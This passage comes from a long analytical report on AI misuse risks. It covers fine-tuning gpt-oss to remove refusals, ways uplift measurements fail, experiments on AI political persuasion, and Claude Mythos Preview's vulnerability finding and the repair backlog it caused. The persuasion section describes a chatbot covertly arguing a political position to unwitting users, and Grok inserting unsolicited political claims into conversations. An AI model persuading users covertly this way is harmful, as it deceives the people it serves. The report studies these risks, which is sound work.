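The biology training made a large difference, partly because the model stopped refusing, though it was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. The cybersecurity training made little difference. The original model had never refused those tasks, and most of its failures came from general problems such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system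 probably could not.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not substantially advance them, and it published the weights partly for that reason. In a later version of the paper, Wallace and colleagues described the "net new harm" as limited. In cybersecurity, this conclusion is based on low scores and a comparison with o3, because the team did not test any other open-weight model there.

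The team admits several limits. Its training data were small and included no real examples of previously unknown software flaws, and more elaborate supporting software might have improved the model's performance. Most tests were harmless stand-ins, and some results were uncertain by several percentage points. The team also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, which may therefore be more capable than they appear. That would make gpt-oss's marginal risk smaller but the absolute risk from open-weight models larger.

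METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR had asked for clear criteria for the "High" level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not share them, so outsiders can't check how close the model came. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had to show OpenAI its account before publishing it. OpenAI also limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days.

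OpenAI chose all the comparison models from those available in mid-2025, and stronger open-weight models have come out since. The study can still serve as a template, but its scores can't justify releasing a model today.

### How measurements go wrong

A model that refuses to answer can score as low as one that does not know the answer. On the questions about creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it declined every one, while the fine-tuned version did better than the human experts. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard, warn that developers' reports often leave readers unable to tell whether a low score reflects a lack of knowledge, safeguards or too little effort in testing. Readers need the refusal rate and, ideally, the score of a version that does not refuse.

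If a model's score keeps rising with more attempts or better tools, elicitation was weak and the testers have not found the model's limit. Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss answer biology questions many times and took the most common answer, but this made no difference to its score. That suggests they had exhausted that technique, though not necessarily others. Tse and colleagues add that advanced models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so even a thorough test may not predict how they will behave after release.

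A saturated test, on which models already match or beat experts, can no longer rule out danger. OpenAI's o3 had outscored experts on three of four biology tests, so METR looked closely at the fourth, ProtocolQA, and asked for extra checks. An earlier version of that test had overstated the models' performance, and OpenAI corrected it and reran every model.

Participants in a trial may use the model badly. Zhang and colleagues often found that a model scored higher on its own than people did with its help, which is the clearest sign of this problem. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph might have helped to diagnose a failed experiment. Practice may not fully solve the problem, because Hong and colleagues found no sign that heavier users did better on the one task where they checked. In METR's view, trials measure a model and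 its users together. Users may improve after release and other developers may build better tools, so a trial can underestimate the eventual uplift.

Scoring can also go wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) re-examined the laboratory trial's transcripts and notebooks. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the model group with choosing the right materials for one task. In their final attempts, only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on step could therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%, and bad advice from the models caused some of what had looked like clumsiness.

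Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the models made serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Developers released four new leading models while the trial was running, so it is hard to publish results before the tested models are out of date. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to fix the model version at the start, which makes it clear what they tested but means the result will be about an old model. Hong and colleagues let participants switch to new models as they appeared. That is closer to how people behave, but it makes any effect harder to attribute to a particular model.

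### Fitting trials to a release

Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its launch, too little time for a trial like Active Site's. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check what the quicker tests predict. In the meantime, a company would rely on the quick tests and tighten its safeguards if a trial turned out badly. METR also wants companies to develop those safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, and to think in advance about which results would trigger their use.

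This works for hosted models, but METR says that the reasoning doesn't hold for irreversible releases. A developer that wants to publish weights could host the model first and publish them after the trial, which would delay publication by several months.

Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Before a trial begins, a developer can still decide the largest rise in participants' success it will tolerate, and recruit enough people to detect a rise of that size.

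## Personalised disinformation: what the evidence shows

Personalised disinformation combines four properties that people often treat as one: the content is false, it persuades, it is tailored to the individual reader, and it reaches many readers. Each can occur without the others. For example, a true message can persuade, while a false message tailored to one voter's worries can fail because it is dull or goes to a spam folder.

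AI has made persuasive and tailored text easy to produce, as false text already was. It has changed delivery least. A campaign still needs accounts that platforms do not close and attentive readers who have some reason to trust the sender. Most experiments pay people to engage with the message, so they measure its effects only after delivery has succeeded.

### How far one conversation moves people

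Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, paired 76,977 adults in the UK with 19 language models. Each model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

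In a 2025 *Nature* study, Hause Lin and colleagues instead tested support for election candidates. American participants exchanged three rounds of messages with a model instructed to stay factual and to tailor its arguments to their political preferences (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). They knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The models included GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek (The Star, *Studies*, 2025). *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) gives results for the United States, Canada and Poland.

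In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI against 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours.

| Experiment | People | Models | Average shift straight afterwards | What remained later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | 19, from small open-weight models to GPT-4.5 | 9.4 points | 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect after a month |
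| Lin and colleagues, United States | 2,306 | Several, including GPT-4o | 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris among likely Trump voters; 1.5 towards Donald Trump among likely Harris voters | About a third after a month |
| Lin and colleagues, Canada and Poland | 1,530 and 2,118 | Several | About 10 points among opposition voters | |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 4,055 | Six, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 13 points (elite debaters: 8.3) | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

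These shifts are average changes on a 100-point scale, not percentages of people who changed sides. The 3.9-point shift was still roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested during the 2016 and 2020 US elections. Voters probably had firm views of Harris and Trump already, but the shift reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared seven leading models and also found them more persuasive than campaign advertisements, with Claude models generally the strongest and Grok the weakest.

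Most of the effect fades. In the 2026 comparison, it fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, although the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. A campaign would therefore have to return to the same people or reach them shortly before they vote.

AI models can also persuade people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask UK adults to sign real petitions, which required a name and an email address. Conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. A disinformation campaign might therefore gain more by getting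 sympathisers to act than by changing opponents' minds, and a study that measures only opinions would miss that effect.

### Facts, true and false

Models persuade mainly by supplying many claims. In the 2025 experiments, telling a model to focus on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, more than storytelling or appeals to moral values did. In the contest with debaters, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

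When models made more claims, their claims were less accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims in the 2025 experiments were rated accurate in fact-checking, but for a March 2025 version of GPT-4o the figure was 62% when it was told to supply facts and 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move people by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. In Lin's experiments, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

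Falsehoods do not seem to make a model more persuasive. When the 2025 team told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the 2026 contest, whether participants felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Someone who needs people to believe a particular lie can't count on a model to make it more convincing than the truth, but readers are unlikely to notice that it is false.

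### What personalisation adds

In the 2025 experiments, personalisation added 0.43 points to the models' persuasive effect. The effect without it was 8.5 points in the *Science* version of the paper, so personalisation made the models about a twentieth more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods, none of which added more than one point. The simplest gave the model a participant's starting opinion and their own explanation of it. The other two used such information, together with details such as age and party, to train either a model or a program that chose between its replies.

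A smaller experiment seemed to find a much larger effect. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher against GPT-4 with these facts than against humans without them. In a simpler analysis, the gain was 0.36 points on a five-point scale, or 9% of its range. Human opponents got no detectable benefit from the same facts. The team measured opinions only straight after the debate and did not score the accuracy of the arguments.

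That comparison changes both the opponent and the information. Isolating the effect of personalisation requires comparing GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them. The original paper reported a significant difference there too, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that finding in *Author Correction* (2026) after discovering a calculation error. Personalisation raised the odds by an estimated 49%, with a plausible range from a 3% fall to a 128% rise. The experiment is therefore compatible with either no benefit or a large one.

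Other results are mixed. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people rated messages that matched their political ideology as more persuasive and were willing to donate more to the politicians who used them.

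Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare. The donation result came from comparing liberal messages with conservative ones, so the gap includes any harm done by a badly matched message. A strong generic message is harder to outperform. Results also depend on the outcome measured. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) separates how persuasive a message seems from how far opinions move, because the two can differ. Sample size also matters, since a trial with 50 debates per condition can't detect an effect of half a point.

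The conversational format may explain the rest. In a conversation, people usually reveal what bothers them, and a model can respond to that without a profile. A profile should help more with a single message, where the writer has to guess. Yet Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, report that tailoring single messages to people's demographic details did not make the messages more persuasive. They tested one model with one style of prompt and regard the result as a lower bound on what AI tailoring can do.

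Longer contact could change these results, though the evidence on it is not about politics. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a model about relationships on five consecutive days. How close people felt to the model and how competent they thought it was depended more on repeated exposure than on personalisation, but personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information.

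None of these experiments tests whether tailoring makes people more likely to open a message, because the participants had agreed to read it. A propagandist may find personal data more useful for getting people to open a message than for persuading them.

### Reaching people in ordinary life

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's political views when they didn't have to discuss politics. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters in three US states. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, the first group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The second group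 had an ordinary chatbot throughout. The third had an ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved it by one point, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A more sensitive index of three questions did show a small stealth effect, about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

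The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When the subject did come up, the mentions were brief and persuaded poorly. Sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people the stealth arguments reached, the effect was about a fifth of the open conversation's. Users also rated the stealth chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

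A determined company could argue harder than the company in the experiment did, or train its model to persuade instead of only giving it instructions. But the experiment assumes that thousands of people already use the chatbot every week. Someone who runs a downloaded open-weight model at home has no such audience and must find one.

As far as outsiders can tell, real cases fit this pattern. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. It had a huge audience, and people quickly noticed. Covert campaigns have trouble reaching a large audience. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial operator had used Claude to run more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X. They interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral. In 2026, Hackenburg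 and colleagues cited reports of covert operations holding two-way text conversations with members of the public, the format that works best in experiments.

The laboratory figures can't simply be multiplied by such numbers, because a like or a one-line reply counts as an interaction but involves much less engagement than a nine-minute discussion. Counts of accounts and interactions also don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. Not many people start political discussions with a chatbot themselves. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting.

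A small average effect can still matter. A shift of one percentage point is enough to decide a close election, and a campaign only needs to persuade people who might vote.

### Whether existing open-weight models are enough

Persuasion does not require a leading model. The 2025 experiments included Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, which shifted people's opinions by about 6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues then had it draft at least 12 versions of each reply and used a second program to pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised its effect to about 9 points, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. By comparison, they estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds only 1.6 points.

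That result slightly overstates what a lone propagandist could do. The program that picked the replies was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service on more than 56,000 persuasive conversations, and few misusers have such a collection. But larger open-weight models need less help. In a separate test of the models behind their chatbot, Velez and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights are public, had about two-thirds of the effect of Anthropic's hosted Claude Sonnet 5.

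The marginal risk of another open-weight release is therefore probably small. Suppose that a campaign gets 1% of its target audience into a conversation. The average shift across the whole audience is the share reached multiplied by the shift per conversation:

- an existing model that moves people by 6 points: 1% × 6 = 0.06 points
- a new model that moves them by 10 points: 1% × 10 = 0.10 points
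- the existing model with twice the reach: 2% × 6 = 0.12 points

In this invented example, doubling the audience has more effect than switching to the better model. A developer who withheld that model would prevent 0.04 points of movement, most of which would fade within months. Withholding a future model would prevent more if it were several times as persuasive, or if it could also win an audience, for instance by running convincing accounts for months without supervision.

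The absolute risk is larger, because the baseline already includes models that persuade better than trained people. Open-weight models also leave detection to the platforms. Anthropic was able to find the network of personas and ban its operator, but if the operator had used downloaded weights, as operators already can, Facebook and X would have had to find the accounts without Anthropic's help.

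### How developers treat persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed persuasion among the most serious risks, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and graded each from "low" to "critical". OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the new version as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". OpenAI explained that it already prohibits using its products to manipulate political views and builds safeguards to support that rule.

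The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had dropped persuasion even from its list of areas for further research. He considered its inclusion one of the best features of the original framework. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or handle it under its other policies. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, welcomed the update overall but criticised it for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. This matters for persuasion because extra training and selection of replies did more to make the small Llama model persuasive than a tenfold increase in computing power would have.

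OpenAI's reasoning is sounder for ChatGPT than for gpt-oss, which it released four months later, because it cannot hold gpt-oss users to such a rule. Its malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss did not cover persuasion. The evidence on small models suggests that a persuasion test would have found little marginal risk, although OpenAI did not give that as its reason for omitting one.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic still have no threshold for persuasion. Any developer that tracks the risk will need more than survey experiments, and Velez and colleagues recommend measuring how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use.

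## Finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities: what the evidence shows

The hard part of a disinformation campaign is reaching people. Cyberattackers can often reach their targets over the internet, but most would-be attackers lack the technical skill to break in. They have to find a flaw in a program, write an exploit that uses it reliably, and run the exploit on a machine that still has the flaw. Even then they usually control only one computer and must move through the network to reach data worth stealing or systems worth shutting down.

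Defending against a flaw also takes several steps. Someone who finds one reports it privately to the program's maintainers, who look after its code. They confirm the flaw, write a correction, called a patch, and release it as an update, which protects only the users who install it. By convention, finders keep the details private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

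A patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Suppose a company takes 30 days to install a patch, and an attacker needs 20 days to write an exploit from it. The attacker then has 10 days to use the exploit. If a model cuts the writing time to one day, the attacker has 29 days. Sometimes attackers don't need to wait for the patch. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an argument by the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can build working exploits from public clues about a flaw, which makes a period of secrecy less useful.

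### What Mythos Preview could do

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave the model to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. The company's researchers had spent the previous month testing it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly simple search for flaws. A copy of the model read a program's code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and another copy then removed trivial findings.

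One test compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model, at writing exploits for Mozilla's Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. These figures count successful attempts, not different flaws. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in the next version of Firefox, and the models attacked the browser's JavaScript engine in a stand-alone shell, without the rest of the browser. The test therefore measures only the skill of turning a known flaw into an exploit. Attacking an up-to-date browser also requires an unfixed flaw and a way past the browser's outer protections. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview did get past these protections in one browser by combining four flaws.

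A broader test covered about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash a model could cause at each, from a simple failure to complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 caused around 250 crashes at the two mildest levels, one at the middle level and none above it. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two mildest levels and gained complete control of ten fully patched programs.

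Carlini and colleagues also gave the model a list of 100 publicly known flaws in Linux, the operating system on most servers. It picked out 40 as potentially exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to write exploits for them succeeded. The ability to exploit known flaws may matter more to ordinary organisations than the ability to find new ones, because many organisations install updates late.

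Cost is part of the capability because it limits who can search for flaws. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The search took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 in total, and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but the total is the fairer figure because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. A criminal group could easily afford the full search, while a lone amateur might have to run a smaller one.

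Mythos Preview also failed at some tasks. It found flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did better at exploits for attackers who already have an account on the machine. It also found a flaw in the software that separates customers' programs on shared cloud computers, but could not write a working exploit for it. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its cyber ranges. However, The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* (2026) notes that the model could take over simulated networks only when they were "small, weakly defended and vulnerable".

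The model also found weaknesses in several of the world's most popular cryptography libraries, which programs use to keep messages and payments secret. The mistakes were in the code rather than in the underlying mathematics, so maintainers could patch them. One, in a library that billions of devices use, would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake of a bank's website.

Outsiders could check little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so Anthropic withheld the details. It published digital fingerprints of some of its reports, which will let outsiders check later whether it has altered them. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist David Lie objected to this in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier, 2026). They called the examples a "highlight reel" and asked how often the model had raised false alarms. A model that raised thousands of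 them would still need a skilled person to sort the results, so it would be much less useful to a beginner.

### The evidence on non-experts

Anthropic's April results include one case in which engineers at the company with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for flaws that would let an attacker run code on a remote machine. They left it running overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning.

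This is an anecdote, because Carlini and colleagues do not say how many engineers tried, how many failed, which programs they chose, or how far the same people would have got with Opus 4.6. The report shows that someone without security training can succeed, but nobody can calculate a success rate from it, let alone an uplift. The engineers are also unusual non-experts, since they work with software for a living at the company that built the model. They fit OpenAI's definition of a novice, but a typical member of the public would not.

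The other results support the anecdote indirectly. With no human help after the first request, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote an exploit that gave complete control of a server. Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw only with human guidance. If a model no longer needs that guidance, a user who can't provide it is at much less of a disadvantage. But the user would still have to choose a victim, avoid detection and turn access into money, and Anthropic's engineers did none of those things.

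A controlled trial would be far more informative. Researchers could give people without security training the same isolated program and count the working exploits they produce with a new model, an older model or ordinary tools. If the effect is as large as the anecdote suggests, the trial could be small. According to the formula for trial sizes, detecting a rise in success from 5% to 50% would take only about 15 people per group. The trial would need no laboratory, and each attempt would take a day rather than weeks if the overnight exploits are typical.

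### Why repair became the bottleneck

By 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, counted 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The partners counted these flaws themselves, and the public can't inspect most of them.

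Open-source projects had much more trouble keeping up. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 of them and reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Another 827 confirmed flaws had not yet been reported.

A company can speed up the search for flaws by paying for more copies of the model, but repair depends on people. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, check that nobody has fixed it already, and write a report. The maintainers then have to design a patch that does not break anything else. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers were already dealing with a large number of poor AI-generated reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

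The count was also low because many reports were only a few weeks old, and perhaps because Anthropic missed patches that maintainers released without an announcement. Later figures help to separate these explanations. The 530 and 75 cover only serious flaws, so a fair comparison has to start from the totals for all severities. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, quotes the May totals from Anthropic's public dashboard. Anthropic (2026) has since updated the dashboard to 2 November.

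| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share patched doubled, but the number of open reports almost tripled because new ones arrived faster than maintainers could deal with them. Some of those reports were recent, but the 90-day window no longer explains the delay for any made before August. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but only 1,862 of these had been reported to maintainers. Anthropic had sent maintainers another 3,225 findings directly, without outside confirmation. The 629 patches are those that maintainers have released, which users may not have installed.

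The November figures give partial evidence on false alarms. The outside firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real. But they had reviewed only about a sixth of nearly 38,000 candidates, starting with those that looked most serious, and "real" includes flaws that were already reported or that maintainers see no reason to fix. Unchecked reports may be less reliable. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the example of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Its maintainers received 34 reports through a newer Anthropic scanning service. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor ones and had yet to assess the other nine.

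VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, harshly criticises the whole programme. It counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those catalogued in 2026, and found that attackers had exploited only two. It takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The low number could also mean that the programme worked, if maintainers patched the flaws before attackers learned of them. VulnCheck also counts 217 fixes, because it uses Anthropic's item-by-item ledger rather than the dashboard's total of 629. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared the criticism with Anthropic's data and found only part of it justified. One problem is that both counts can miss flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products.

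VulnCheck's count of duplicate findings is worrying for a different reason. The ledger listed two in early September and more than 1,600 by November. VulnCheck's explanation is that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find the same flaw. In these cases the flaw was reported or fixed, but an attacker who found it would have kept quiet.

Volunteers do much of the repair work, and most of the people who assess and patch the flaws described here are unpaid. *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026) reports that the group that handles security reports for the OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, stopped handling them from 17 September to 6 October to give people a rest. The group still published 34 flaws that month, its highest total so far.

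Companies that repair their own code fix flaws faster. In the first three weeks of Anthropic's Claude Security service, customers used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Models can therefore help repair flaws as well as find them, but someone with authority over the code has to accept the change.

### Whether smaller models find the same flaws

Within days of the Mythos Preview announcement, the security company AISLE questioned whether finding these flaws required a leading model. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how the company isolated the code containing the flaws Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight models it tried detected the FreeBSD flaw, including the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. The larger gpt-oss model explained it in full, but another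 open-weight model classified the code as secure.

Finding a flaw in a short extract is much easier than finding it among hundreds of files. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the small models were told where to look and given hints about what to look for. Fort says in his own post that the tests do not show that open models could find and exploit the flaw from start to finish. After a reader's challenge, AISLE also gave six models the corrected FreeBSD code, three times each. All but the larger gpt-oss model reported a flaw that was no longer there at least once, and three did so every time. Someone who relied on those three to search a whole operating system would be overwhelmed by false alarms.

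AISLE's own discoveries are better evidence, as Fort argued in the comments on a copy of the same post. Its system uses several companies' models and had found more than 180 confirmed flaws by April. Fort adds in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that it found three more in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning there. AISLE sells this kind of service, so it has an interest in showing that the system around a model matters more than the model. Its record shows that a skilled team can find serious flaws without Mythos Preview, but not that a beginner with a downloaded model could, because AISLE's security experts built the system that directs the search and checks the results.

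The small models fell much further short of Mythos Preview at writing exploits. They could discuss how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw, but none found Mythos Preview's solution to the hardest part, and AISLE did not test whether the alternatives they suggested would work. Most of the marginal risk of publishing a new model's weights therefore comes from its ability to write exploits. Existing open-weight models can already help a competent person find flaws, but a new one that also wrote reliable exploits without help would give non-experts an ability they do not have now.

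### Who gains

Anthropic expects defenders to gain more in the long run. Carlini and colleagues compare language models with fuzzing tools, which also raised fears of helping attackers at first but are now a standard part of defence. They expect developers will eventually use models to catch flaws before releasing their code, leaving fewer to exploit. They accept that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release such models carelessly.

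Schneier (2026) expected the opposite order, with defenders ahead first. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, he called the launch "very much a PR play" but took the capability seriously. He thought AISLE's results pointed to a current advantage for defenders, who only have to find a flaw, while attackers also have to exploit it. He expected this advantage to shrink as stronger models became public, leaving many attackers with abilities that "far outstrip their skills". By June he thought this was happening quickly. *The Anthropic 'Fable' saga proves* (Berkman Klein Center, 2026) quotes him as writing that better supporting software already gave other models similar capabilities.

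A defender who finds a flaw must still patch it and get the patch installed everywhere, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave two further reasons why attackers can use AI more freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). First, an automated system can check immediately whether an exploit has worked, but defence often has no clear sign of success. Second, an attacker can try again after a failure, but defenders work on systems in use, where a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down a business, so a person has to approve each step.

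These positions conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different periods and different software. A browser maker with paid staff and automatic updates can fix a newly found flaw and protect its users within weeks, but a hospital with old equipment may never receive a patch. Schneier and Lie were particularly worried about software like the hospital's. They expected Mythos Preview to be weakest on medical devices and industrial control systems, which resemble little of its training data, but thought that an attacker who knew the field could make up for that. They also argued that fifty large companies can't replace the expertise of a whole research community.

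Whether defenders eventually win also depends on how many flaws software contains. If models could remove nearly all of them from important software, attackers would have few left to exploit. But AISLE's three extra discoveries in FreeBSD show that one thorough search does not find every flaw, and developers keep writing new code. The argument that defenders will win in the long run therefore depends on checking code before release, and it barely applies to software already in use that nobody maintains.

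### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

The predicted wave of attacks did not arrive for most of 2026. Martin reported on 22 September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security tests. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords and keys.

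Two months later, on 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using software that security professionals had built to test their own defences, and running it with cheap open models or with hosted models accessed through illegal resellers. The FBI had already warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one of these tools. The same tool was reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October.

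According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new, the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The tools worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run on many targets at once. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks rather than change what attackers want. In the formula for added harm, the tools mainly increase the number of attempts.

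The NCSC described the effect as "an uplift in capability", but its evidence comes from incidents, not from a comparison of similar attackers with and without AI. The rise could partly reflect better detection, especially since these tools are noisy and easy to spot. The agency warned that later versions might be stealthier, and it expects the targets to become more serious. Its *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years.

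None of these attacks needed Mythos Preview. Withholding one more open-weight model of the kind attackers already use would have prevented few of them, and the resellers show that hosting a model doesn't prevent misuse if the provider fails to control its accounts. The case for withholding is stronger for a model that can write exploits for new flaws, because the advice that would have stopped most of the autumn attacks, such as changing exposed passwords, would offer much less protection against flaws that have no patch yet.

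## Making dangerous biological and chemical agents: what the evidence shows

A laboratory experiment may take days to fail and give little clue as to why, while someone who writes an exploit can find out within seconds whether it works. Laboratory work also requires manual labour, equipment and materials, which a language model can't supply. Models now beat most experts on written biology questions, so the dispute is mainly over how much good answers help a person who has never worked in a laboratory.

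### The stages between intention and harm

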